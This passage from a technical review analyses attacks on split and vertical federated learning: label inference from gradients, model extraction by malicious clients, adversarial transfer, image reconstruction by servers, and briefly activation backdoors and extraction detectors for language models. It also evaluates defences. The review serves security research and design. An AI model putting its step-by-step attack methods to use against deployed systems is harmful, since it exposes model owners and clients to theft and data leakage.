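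In an active version of the attack, the party enlarges its parameter updates so that the top part relies more on that party. With 40 labels, this raised accuracy to 84.84 per cent on training images but only to 63.42 per cent on test images. The party's share of the features matters more. On Criteo, a two-class set of advertising records, the passive attack hardly worked when the party had an eighth of the features, but both attacks passed 65 per cent accuracy once it had over 35 per cent of them.

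### Does completion work only when the labels are easy?

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Revisiting Label Inference Attacks in Vertical Federated Learning* that label inference attacks succeed mainly because the features already fall into the same groups as the labels. They tested this by merging classes, for example by labelling digits only as odd or even. On MNIST, the completion attack's score fell from 93.90 to 18.66 per cent.

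That drop comes from how they score the attack. They divide its accuracy by the rate for random guessing on the new task and multiply by the rate on the old one, so a perfect attack on a two-class task would score only 20 per cent. Without the rescaling, 18.66 becomes 93.3 per cent, which means the attacker told odd from even about as reliably as it had recognised digits. A second attack, which clusters activations, goes from 85.54 per cent on digits to 85.0 per cent on odd versus even after the same correction. The MNIST results therefore don't show that completion depends on easy labels.

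Their proof that each layer contains more information about the label than the one before also has a problem. It treats the label as something the last layer produces, but a layer computes its output from its input, so it cannot add information about the true label. Later layers can still make the label easier to infer, which fits another of their experiments. Moving the cut three layers towards the input lowered completion accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 43.22 to 29.20 per cent, while the model's own accuracy stayed at about 60 per cent. Both results use the same ten classes, so the rescaling does not affect the comparison.

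### Recovering labels from gradients

*LEA* (2026) notes that the success of completion depends largely on having enough labelled cases. A malicious party can instead get labels from gradients. In the simplest vertical systems, the server has no layers and just adds up the parties' class scores. With cross-entropy, only the true label's entry in the gradient for those scores is negative, so the party can read the label from the signs. Fu and colleagues recovered every training label this way on all six of their datasets. The same gradient also gives the party the model's class probabilities, and therefore its full prediction.

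When the server does have layers, the signs of the gradients no longer reveal the labels directly. In *ExPLoit*, Kariyappa and Qureshi therefore train a surrogate top part together with a guessed label for each case. Their loss rewards gradients that match the server's, confident guesses that agree with the surrogate's predictions, and the right share of cases in each class. The attacker needs no labelled examples and does not know the server's architecture, but it knows the number of classes and how common each one is.

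This attack recovered up to 99.53 per cent of labels. On CIFAR-100 it recovered 94.38 per cent after ten epochs of split training, compared with 15.3 per cent for completion. Liu and colleagues conclude that gradient attacks are weaker than researchers had believed, but the two types they discuss either read the gradients' signs or classify the gradients, and neither trains a surrogate.

A party could use the recovered labels to complete its model, as Fu and colleagues suggest for labels inferred from gradient signs. Keeping labels on the server is therefore weak protection when clients see a separate gradient for every case. Averaging gradients over a batch makes recovery harder but still possible. *Vertical Federated Learning* (2022), a survey, describes attackers who search for labels that reproduce the averaged gradient. Completing the model with purchased labels requires no gradients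 beyond those used in honest training.

### Adversarial inputs from one party

A malicious party can alter only its own features, so it can use only its own part of the input gradient, g₁. If the Euclidean norm of its change is limited to ε, it can raise the victim's loss by at most about ε‖g₁‖. When all K parties' parts of the gradient have equal Euclidean norms, this is 1/√K of the increase an attacker controlling every feature could achieve, or 71 per cent with two parties. FGSM instead limits the change to each feature separately, and the fraction falls to 1/K, or half with two parties, if the absolute values of the gradient entries have the same sum for each party.

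These limits assume that the attacker knows g₁. A completed surrogate only approximates g₁ because it was trained without the other parties' features. Suppose a loan model relies on income when spending looks normal and on spending when income is missing. A party that sees only spending cannot tell which case applies, so its surrogate may give the wrong gradient even if it predicts most labels correctly. High label accuracy is therefore weaker evidence of transfer here than in the baseline arrangement.

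The attacker can also ignore its features and send an altered activation, which need not correspond to any real record. A limit on feature changes then does little to constrain the attacker unless the server also checks activations. The specification should state which the attacker may change, features or activations.

*SecureSplit* (Dou, Cui and colleagues, 2026) studies a related threat, a backdoor, in which malicious clients alter activations during training so that the top part learns to give a chosen label whenever a hidden trigger appears. This needs a separate threat model because the attacker changes the model itself.

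### In a U-shaped split, the server cannot block predictions

In a U-shaped split, the client sends its activation to the server, receives the middle layers' output, and computes the class scores and loss itself. This keeps the labels private, but it also means the server cannot refuse prediction queries, because every client needs the middle layers' output to train and can turn it into a prediction with its own last layers. The server has this limitation whatever attack the client uses.

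If the client in the running example also held the last fully connected layer, N would fall from 5 to 4. It would also see both the input and the output of the four missing layers. Write M for the server's middle layers and S for the surrogate's version of them. The client can then train S to minimise

‖S(A) − M(A)‖²

for every activation A it has sent. This needs no labels, and each image gives the client a whole vector to match instead of one class. The extraction methods that worked so well with open prediction queries are available too.

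Gradient queries also become more powerful. In the baseline, the client can choose only among ten labels for an activation. Here the client calculates the gradient at the second cut, so it can send the server any vector v. The server backpropagates v and returns Jᵀv, where J is the Jacobian of the middle layers. If v has a 1 in one position and zeros elsewhere, the server returns one row of J.

Such queries also train the server's layers in a useless direction, but the client can reduce the damage. If it sends a thousandth of v, the reply is also a thousandth as large, and the client can multiply it back up. With plain gradient descent, the effect on the server's parameters shrinks by the same factor. Rounding would eventually limit how far the client can scale v down.

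The specification also has to cover whether the server gives its layers to the clients after training. If it does, a malicious client has the whole model and needs no surrogate.

### SLADV makes the server the attacker

The server in a U-shaped split may be malicious instead. *On the Robustness of Split Learning against Adversarial Attacks* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2023) introduced an attack called SLADV for this case. The server knows its middle layers and sees the clients' activations, but doesn't know the labels or the architecture and parameters of the clients' layers. It also has some unlabelled images of its own. After training, the server hands its layers to the clients, who deploy the complete model, and the server then tries to fool it.

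The server trains shadow input layers, C′, to replace the clients' real ones, C. Its similarity objective is

ℒ_sim = ‖C′(x′) − C(x)‖

x′ is one of the server's images and x is one of a client's. The images are unrelated, so minimising this distance alone would push C′ towards giving the same typical activation for every image. But the server also adds α times the gradient of ℒ_sim to the gradients it returns, which pulls the clients' layers towards the shadow layers. The server has no last layers to compute a loss with, so it builds an adversarial example by altering an image so that the middle layers' output points in a different direction.

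Fan and colleagues tested this with ten clients and a ResNet18 trained on CIFAR-10. The clients held the first two layers and the last one, and the server held the fifteen in between. With 4,096 images and α = 1, the attack lowered the model's accuracy by 27.84 to 35.22 points, depending on where the server's images came from. The attack worked better with CIFAR-100 images than with CIFAR-10 images, so the server did not need data from the same task.

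Most of the accuracy loss occurred only when the server tampered with the gradients it returned. Without tampering (α = 0), the attack lowered accuracy by only 10.87 to 15.15 points, compared with 41.58 points at α = 100 with CIFAR-100 images. Larger values of α also lowered the model's accuracy before any attack, from about 81 per cent at α = 0 to about 76 per cent at α = 100. Tampering may therefore make the victim model more fragile as well as making the surrogate more similar to it.

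These results should be compared with a random-noise control. The perturbation limit was 0.3, which is about 76/255 if pixels run from 0 to 1, more than nine times the common limit of 8/255. The attack as printed would also leave the image unchanged, apart from rounding errors. It takes one step from an unaltered image to reduce the cosine similarity between the original and altered outputs, but these outputs are identical at the start, so their similarity is at its maximum and its gradient is zero. The code may start from a random perturbation instead, but then part of the measured damage could come from that noise.

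Giving the clients more input layers weakened the malicious server's attack, but a malicious client would know those layers. When the server used CIFAR-10 images, the attack reduced accuracy by 29.86 points at the shallowest setting and 15.89 at the deepest, or 18.56 at the deepest if the shadow layers were deeper too.

### Device-cloud inference

In device-cloud inference, a camera or phone runs the first layers of a trained model and a cloud server runs the rest. The server no longer updates its layers, and it returns no gradients. Unlike the malicious client, the attacker may never have contributed training data.

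The specification has to distinguish between an attacker who can read the layers stored on the device and one who sees only the activations the device sends. The first starts with white-box access to those layers, much like the malicious client after training. The second does not know the parameters of either part of the model.

Rossolini, Brau and colleagues (2025) tested the second attacker in *Exploiting edge features for transferable adversarial attacks in distributed machine learning*. They say it could arise if secure hardware on the device leaks activations too slowly for anyone to extract all the parameters, or if a company offers both parts as a service and lets its users see the activations.

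The attacker first works out the shape of the activations, which arrive as flat lists of numbers. Neighbouring positions in an image tend to have similar values, so the correlations between the numbers repeat at regular intervals that show the image's width. With 512 activations, this gave the correct width in every case tested. The attacker then adds small conversion layers to a surrogate so that its activations have the same shape, and trains it with the loss

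ℒ = α‖C′(x) − C(x)‖² + βℒ_out

The first term compares activations for the same image, which SLADV's objective does not do. The last term compares the surrogate's final output with the victim's output, or with the true label if the attacker cannot see the victim's output. Rossolini and colleagues set both weights to 0.5 for the main tests.

They trained a VGG16 surrogate on 5,000 CIFAR-10 test images and attacked victim models with other images. In the comparison they highlight, PGD with a limit of 8/255 transferred 96 per cent of the time when the surrogate used intercepted activations and 61 per cent when it did not. The perturbation limit was the same in both cases, so random damage to the images is unlikely to explain the gap.

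Access to activations still helped when the surrogate was trained without the victim's predictions. In an attack that combined a surrogate with up to 100 queries to a ResNet56, the attack succeeded 95.7 per cent of the time with a surrogate trained on activations and true labels, and 69.6 per cent with one trained on the victim's full scores but no activations. The attack still used the victim's answers to refine each example, so the result applies only to hiding predictions during surrogate training.

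The depth of the cut also matters. On SVHN, PGD at 8/255 fooled a VGG16 victim 69 per cent of the time when the attacker had no access to its activations. The rate rose to 86, 90 and 94 per cent when the attacker intercepted activations after the first, second and third blocks. Placing the surrogate's cut at a very different depth from the victim's could cancel the benefit or even make transfer worse. The attacker can avoid this by training several surrogates with different cuts and keeping the one most accurate on clean images, which tended to transfer best.

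An attacker who can read the device's layers can compute activations for any image and put the real layers in the surrogate. This attacker should therefore do at least as well as one who only intercepts activations, but these experiments do not measure the difference.

### Split fine-tuning of language models

The same questions apply when a client and server fine-tune a language model together, but two answers change. If the task is to predict the next word, each word in a text is the label for the words before it, so a malicious client is unlikely to lack labelled data. If the layout is U-shaped, the client computes the next-word probabilities itself.

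Fu and colleagues also tested label inference on a text task, using the language model BERT to sort questions and answers from Yahoo into ten topics. Each party had half of the text and its own BERT, and the server had four fully connected layers. With 100 labelled examples, the attacker predicted 63.70 per cent of test labels correctly, compared with 71.67 per cent for the complete model. Its accuracy on training examples was almost the same, at 63.35 per cent, so there was no sign of the label memorisation seen with CIFAR-10.

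This evidence comes from a classifier where the client already holds nearly all of the language model. It is weak evidence about a service that keeps most of a text-generating model on its server, because the client would have to copy many more layers. A security claim about such a service needs to be tested on a model with its layers divided that way.

### Who knows what

| Attacker | Layers it knows | Layers it lacks | Labels | Gradients | Predictions |
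|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Client in split federated training | First | Server's | Supplies its own | For any activation and label | None, by assumption |
| Passive party in vertical training | Its own first layers | Top part and other parties' layers | None, or a few from elsewhere | For its activations with the true labels, or batch averages | Not needed for training |
| Client in a U-shaped split | First and last | Middle | Keeps its own | For any vector it sends back | Always, during training |
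| Server in a U-shaped split | Middle | First and last | None | Receives the clients' at the second cut | None |
| Device-cloud attacker who reads the device | First | Cloud's | By assumption | None | Usually, if the device shows the answer |
| Device-cloud attacker who intercepts activations | None | All | By assumption | None | By assumption |

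## Choosing where to cut the model and which defences to add

The 2023 tests showed that an owner can make the model harder to copy by keeping more layers on the server. But each client then runs fewer layers, which makes it easier for a curious server to reconstruct images from the activations. Moving layers back to the clients better protects their data but makes the model easier to copy.

A designer can take the decision in this order:

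1. Choose a reconstruction attack, and the smallest reconstruction error the clients will accept.
2. Among the cuts that meet this limit, take the one that leaves the most layers on the server.
3. At that cut, run Train-ME with as many images as a real client would have, and test whether the surrogate's adversarial examples fool the model.
4. If the attack works too well, add a defence and repeat both tests, because a defence against copying can also change how much the activations reveal.

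### How a server reconstructs images

Li and colleagues measured this risk in 2023 with a server that follows the protocol but tries to reconstruct the clients' images. The server has 10,000 CIFAR-10 images of its own, and it has the client-side layers because it averages them. It runs its images through those layers and trains a decoder network to turn the activations back into images. It can then decode the activations that clients send.

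The error measure is the mean squared error between the original image x and the reconstruction x̂:

MSE = [(x̂₁ − x₁)² + (x̂₂ − x₂)² + … + (x̂ₙ − xₙ)²] / n

Here n is the number of values in the image. A higher error means better protection. On pixels that run from 0 to 1, an MSE of 0.025 means a typical error of about 0.16 per pixel, or 40 brightness levels out of 255. A server that ignored the activations and guessed the dataset's average colour for every pixel would have an MSE of only about 0.06, so at 0.025 the server has recovered more than half of the variation in the pixels.

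### Picking the cut from an error threshold

Li and colleagues' *EMGAN* requires an error above 0.025 and gives the client the fewest layers that achieve it. It suggests estimating this number by trying each cut in turn on a similar dataset. For VGG-11, the client gets six layers on CIFAR-10 (N = 5) and five on CIFAR-100 (N = 6). Any further client layer would help a malicious client and is not needed to meet the threshold.

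The 2023 paper reports a much lower error for the same network and dataset, 0.0114 with six client layers and 0.0217 with seven, so neither cut would pass. Li and colleagues do not explain the difference. The decoder may have been stronger in one test, or the pixel scale may have changed. Going from a 0-to-1 scale to a −1-to-1 scale multiplies the error by four. A threshold therefore means little unless the designer also states the pixel scale, the decoder and the images the server has.

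Even if six client layers protect the images, they leave the model exposed, because Train-ME came within about a point of the victim's accuracy at this cut.

### A stronger reconstruction attack

Averaging the client-side layers on a separate machine, as Thapa and colleagues do, would block the 2023 reconstruction attack. It would not block SDAR, which Zhu, Luo and colleagues designed for a server that never sees those layers (*Passive Inference Attacks on Split Learning via Adversarial Regularization*, 2023). SDAR is roughly Train-ME in reverse. The server already has the last layers and uses its own labelled images to train a substitute for the first ones. It also trains a discriminator, a network that distinguishes the substitute's activations from the client's, and adjusts the substitute to make the two harder to tell apart. A decoder trained on the substitute's activations then works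 on the client's too.

Zhu and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-20, scaling the pixels from 0 to 1. When the client held 15 of the 20 layers and the server had as many images as the client, the error was 0.0212, below the *EMGAN* threshold of 0.025. When the server had only a twentieth as many images, the error rose to 0.0297, but Zhu and colleagues still describe the reconstructions as precise. An error above the threshold therefore does not guarantee that the images are unrecognisable.

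Moving the cut even deeper did not secure the images. When Zhu and colleagues left the server only a single layer with 650 parameters, the reconstruction error was still falling as training went on. An owner who chose that cut would also give away nearly the whole model.

The shape of the network also affects how much it leaks. A similar network without shortcut connections had an error of 0.0350 at the 15-layer cut, and networks with fewer filters per layer leaked less because their activations contain fewer numbers. A designer could therefore look for a place to cut that is narrow as well as deep. Zhu and colleagues did not test whether the network's shape also affects copying.

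### Computing power and energy

Clients' hardware may rule out some cuts. *P3SL* (2025), which lets each device have its own cut, found that an earlier cut in a 16-layer VGG network uses less energy for computing but more for communication, and leaks more of the data. If devices can choose their own cuts, the threat model should assume the deepest one available, because a malicious client can claim to have a powerful device.

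The same conflict arises with language models. *Securing LLMs in the Wild* (2026) describes reconstruction as trivial when the model is cut after layer 2 or 3, where activations still behave almost like the original words. Reconstruction is difficult after layer 30 of 32, but the device then does over 90 per cent of the computation. Systems often cut at layer 12 or 16, where the activations still carry personal information and the structure of the text. In a 32-layer model, this would give a malicious client a third to a half of the layers.

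### L1 regularisation of the client's layers

If no cut protects both sides well enough, the owner can try to make the client's layers less useful to a thief. In 2023, Li and colleagues did this with L1 regularisation, which adds a penalty on the size of the client-side weights to the training loss:

total loss = ℒ + λ(|w₁| + |w₂| + …)

The penalty pushes many weights towards zero, which limits the features those layers can extract. A larger λ strengthens the penalty. The next table shows results for N = 5, with Train-ME using 1,000 images. Accuracy and fidelity are percentages, and the lead is the real model's accuracy minus the copy's.

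| λ | Real model | Copy | Lead | Fidelity | Reconstruction error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 91.71 | 90.23 | 1.48 | 94.73 | 0.0114 |
| 0.00005 | 90.43 | 87.45 | 2.98 | 91.10 | 0.0270 |
| 0.0001 | 88.37 | 82.18 | 6.19 | 86.01 | 0.0239 |
| 0.0002 | 85.00 | 76.45 | 8.55 | 80.78 | 0.0145 |

The mildest setting lowers the real model's accuracy by 1.28 points and widens its lead over the copy from 1.48 to 2.98 points. The strongest lowers accuracy by 6.71 points and widens the lead to 8.55, but it leaves the real model less accurate than the copy of the undefended model. The middle setting is the most efficient, adding 4.71 points to the lead for a 3.34-point loss of accuracy.

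L1 regularisation is a much weaker defence when the client holds one more layer. At N = 4, the strongest setting lowers the real model's score by 8.49 points and widens its lead only from 0.43 to 2.40. It therefore cannot make up for a cut that leaves too many layers with the client.

The mildest setting also seems to protect the images, since it more than doubles the reconstruction error. But the error falls as λ rises, and most of the benefit is gone at the strongest setting. Li and colleagues give one figure per setting with no measure of variation, so this pattern may not be reliable. Zhu and colleagues found that L1 regularisation made almost no difference to SDAR, in which the server applied the same penalty to its substitute. Their penalty factors were larger, so the two experiments are not directly comparable.

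L1 regularisation addresses Train-ME, but the tests do not include an attacker who adapts to it. This attacker might retrain the weakened layers on its own images. It could also omit the penalty when updating its copy, because each client trains its own layers. With one malicious client in ten, the average would change little, and the owner could avoid the problem by shrinking the weights after averaging.

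Li and colleagues did not repeat their adversarial attacks on the regularised models. It is unclear whether targeted attacks still transfer at the copies' fidelity of 81 to 91 per cent.

### Withholding gradients when the loss is low

*EMGAN* proposes a defence that reduces accuracy less. The server computes the average training loss and returns a gradient only when a client's loss is above β times that average. EMGAN trains its generators to make images with a low loss, so the attacker's loss is usually below the threshold. Withholding a gradient at low loss has little effect on an honest client, because that gradient is small.

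With this defence, EMGAN's accuracy fell from about 81 to 38 per cent for an attacker without images. For an attacker with a few images, it fell by 8 points to 75 per cent. Li and colleagues write that the second attacker had 1 per cent of the training data, but the drop fits the result for 0.1 per cent, or 50 images. They say honest clients were unaffected, but they do not give the real model's accuracy or the value of β.

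The 75 per cent is close to the 76 per cent that an attacker with 50 images reached without a generator, by training its surrogate from the first epoch. The defence seems to remove only what the gradients contributed to the attack. With 200 images, the attack without a generator reached 84.56 per cent. Neither this attack nor Train-ME uses the returned gradients to build the surrogate, so withholding them would not help against either.

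The defence also requires honest clients to have much more data than the attacker. If a phone has only fifty photographs, the model can nearly memorise them during training, which gives the phone a low loss too. The server then can't distinguish the phone from an attacker, and Li and colleagues report that the defence stops working in this case.

This rule was not tested against an attacker who knows it. If the server compares a batch's average loss with the threshold, a few wrongly labelled images could lift a malicious batch above it. Checking each image separately would prevent this, but it would not block queries that send one activation with all ten labels. The nine wrong labels usually give a high loss, so the server would answer those queries.

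### Hiding the images so that the cut can come earlier

*EMGAN* suggests that protecting images better would also protect the model. If the activations reveal less about the images, the client needs fewer layers and the server can keep more. Unlike withholding gradients, this would make Train-ME harder.

Zhu and colleagues tested one such defence, decorrelation, which trains the client's layers to make activations depend less on the images. Their attacker knew about the defence and trained its substitute the same way. On CIFAR-100, a medium setting raised the reconstruction error from 0.0220 to 0.0414 and lowered training accuracy from 96.32 to 94.31 per cent. The strongest setting raised the error only to 0.0433, and training accuracy fell to 74.57 per cent. Zhu and colleagues reject the defence because the attack still visibly worked at the strongest setting and the accuracy loss was large.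 The medium setting looks like a better trade-off than they suggest, although accuracy on new images may have fallen more than training accuracy did.

Newer defences leave larger gaps in the evidence:

- **Noise.** *P3SL* looks for the least noise that meets a privacy target at each cut, with earlier cuts needing more. It sets the noise using an older attack called UnSplit. In Zhu and colleagues' tests on ResNet-20, UnSplit recovered nothing recognisable at any cut, so noise that is just enough to stop it may not stop SDAR.

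- **Compression.** *LightSplit* (2026) shrinks the activations and the returned gradients, which also reduces communication. It pulls activations from the same class towards a shared centre, so that an attacker should learn at most what an average member of the class looks like. It covers only passive reconstruction. The grouping could even help Train-ME, because a surrogate needs fewer labelled images when the client's layers have already separated the classes.

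- **Filtering.** Higgins, Razavi-Far and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Privacy-Preserving Split Learning*, add an autoencoder, a network that compresses and rebuilds the activation, to remove a sensitive attribute. In some settings, the server's task lost about 4 per cent in performance and the attacker's more than 20. They designed it for a model that has finished training, so it would need new tests in split training.

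Encryption can hide activations completely, but it is slow and may force a cut that leaves little of the model on the server. Khan and Michalas describe schemes that use homomorphic encryption, which lets a server compute on encrypted data. In these schemes the server runs only one fully connected layer, so a malicious client would have to copy only that layer. Function secret sharing instead divides the computation between servers so that neither sees the data. Khan and Michalas report that it needs less communication than homomorphic encryption but is still far from practical. *Split Happens* (2025) uses function secret sharing, but the attacker in its inversion attack is one of the servers rather than the client.

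### Protected hardware

The most direct defence against Train-ME is to keep the client's layers in isolated hardware, called a trusted execution environment (TEE), so that the client cannot read them.

Running every layer inside a TEE is simple but slow, so many designs protect only some layers. *Amulet* (2025), a system for running shielded models faster, warns that the unprotected part still contains some of what the model learned. *TensorShield* (2025), which also protects models on devices, notes that the important parts of a model are not necessarily in its first or last layers, so protecting a fixed block may miss them. Disguising the unprotected weights also adds delay. *Amulet* reports that one scheme that does this, ArrowCloak, has about 1.5 times the delay of an earlier one.

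TEESlice avoids some of this by separating the private weights before training. According to the review *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (2026), it then shields only those weights, which leaves an attacker with about as much as black-box access would give. A split system could perhaps do the same by giving clients a public network and keeping the jointly trained additions in the TEE.

All these designs protect a trained model. In split training, the hardware would also have to run backpropagation and update the weights at every step, so the reported delays do not indicate how long training would take. The owner would also have to encrypt the activations as they leave the TEE. Otherwise, a client could get a working copy of the model by training new top layers on the activations, as in Train-ME, and using the sealed layers as they are. To build adversarial examples, the client would also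 have to imitate the sealed layers.

### Monitoring queries

Some defences look for suspicious queries. *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (2026) compares recent queries to a language model with a sample of ordinary ones. In a test on sentiment classification, the detector caught the original attack 84 per cent of the time when the attacker sent 5 per cent of the traffic, and 70 per cent of the time when the attacker also chose queries that looked ordinary. When the attacker sent 10 per cent of the traffic or more, the detector caught both versions every time. Choosing ordinary-looking queries also made the stolen copy worse.

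A split server has an advantage here because each query comes from an identified client, whose traffic the server can examine separately. But the activations change throughout training, so the server would have to keep updating its sample of ordinary queries. A hospital with unusual patients might also look like an attacker. *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (2025) likewise finds that how well monitoring works varies greatly with the attack and the legitimate users.

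A server can also monitor its own layers. *A Survey on Split Learning for LLM Fine-Tuning* describes SafeSplit, which compares the server's parameters before and after each client's training to find malicious clients. *HealSplit* (2025) defends split federated training against poisoned data, labels and activations. Either might catch an attacker who sends noise, but both target clients that damage the model. No monitor can detect a client that trains honestly and runs Train-ME afterwards.

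### Limiting the damage after a copy

Adversarial training can make a copied model less useful for attacks, though it does not stop the copying. Xiong and colleagues tested their defence in federated learning, where each client can build adversarial examples on its own. In split training, ten-step adversarial training would take about eleven exchanges with the server per batch instead of one. Honest clients would also have to send many slightly altered versions of each image, the kind of pattern a query monitor might look for.

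Watermarks and fingerprints can help an owner prove theft, but they do not prevent attacks on the real model. *Client-Cooperative Split Learning* (Deng, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) combines noise on the activations with watermarks that link the stages of training. One client supplies the data and the others train parts of the model, so the setup does not match the malicious client here. *Adversarial Example Based Fingerprinting for Robust Copyright Protection in Split Learning* (2025) uses adversarial examples to identify a model in a system with a single client. Such fingerprints might work better on Train-ME copies than a mark in the server's parameters, because a copy that shares the victim's weaknesses may give the same wrong answers to the owner's test inputs.

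### Comparing the defences

| Defence | Does it hinder Train-ME? | Tested against an attacker who knows of it? | Main cost or gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| More server layers | Yes | Yes | Easier image reconstruction |
| L1 regularisation | Yes, at N = 5 | Not for copying | 1.28 to 6.71 points of accuracy |
| Withholding gradients at low loss | No | No | Fails when honest clients have little data |
| Decorrelation | Only by allowing an earlier cut | Yes, for reconstruction | Accuracy falls sharply at strong settings |
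| Protected hardware | Yes, if it also hides activations | Not in split training | Slower computation, unmeasured for training |
| Query monitoring | No | Yes, for language-model predictions | Needs up-to-date samples of honest queries |
| Adversarial training | No, but attacks may transfer less | Not in split training | About eleven exchanges per batch with ten-step PGD |
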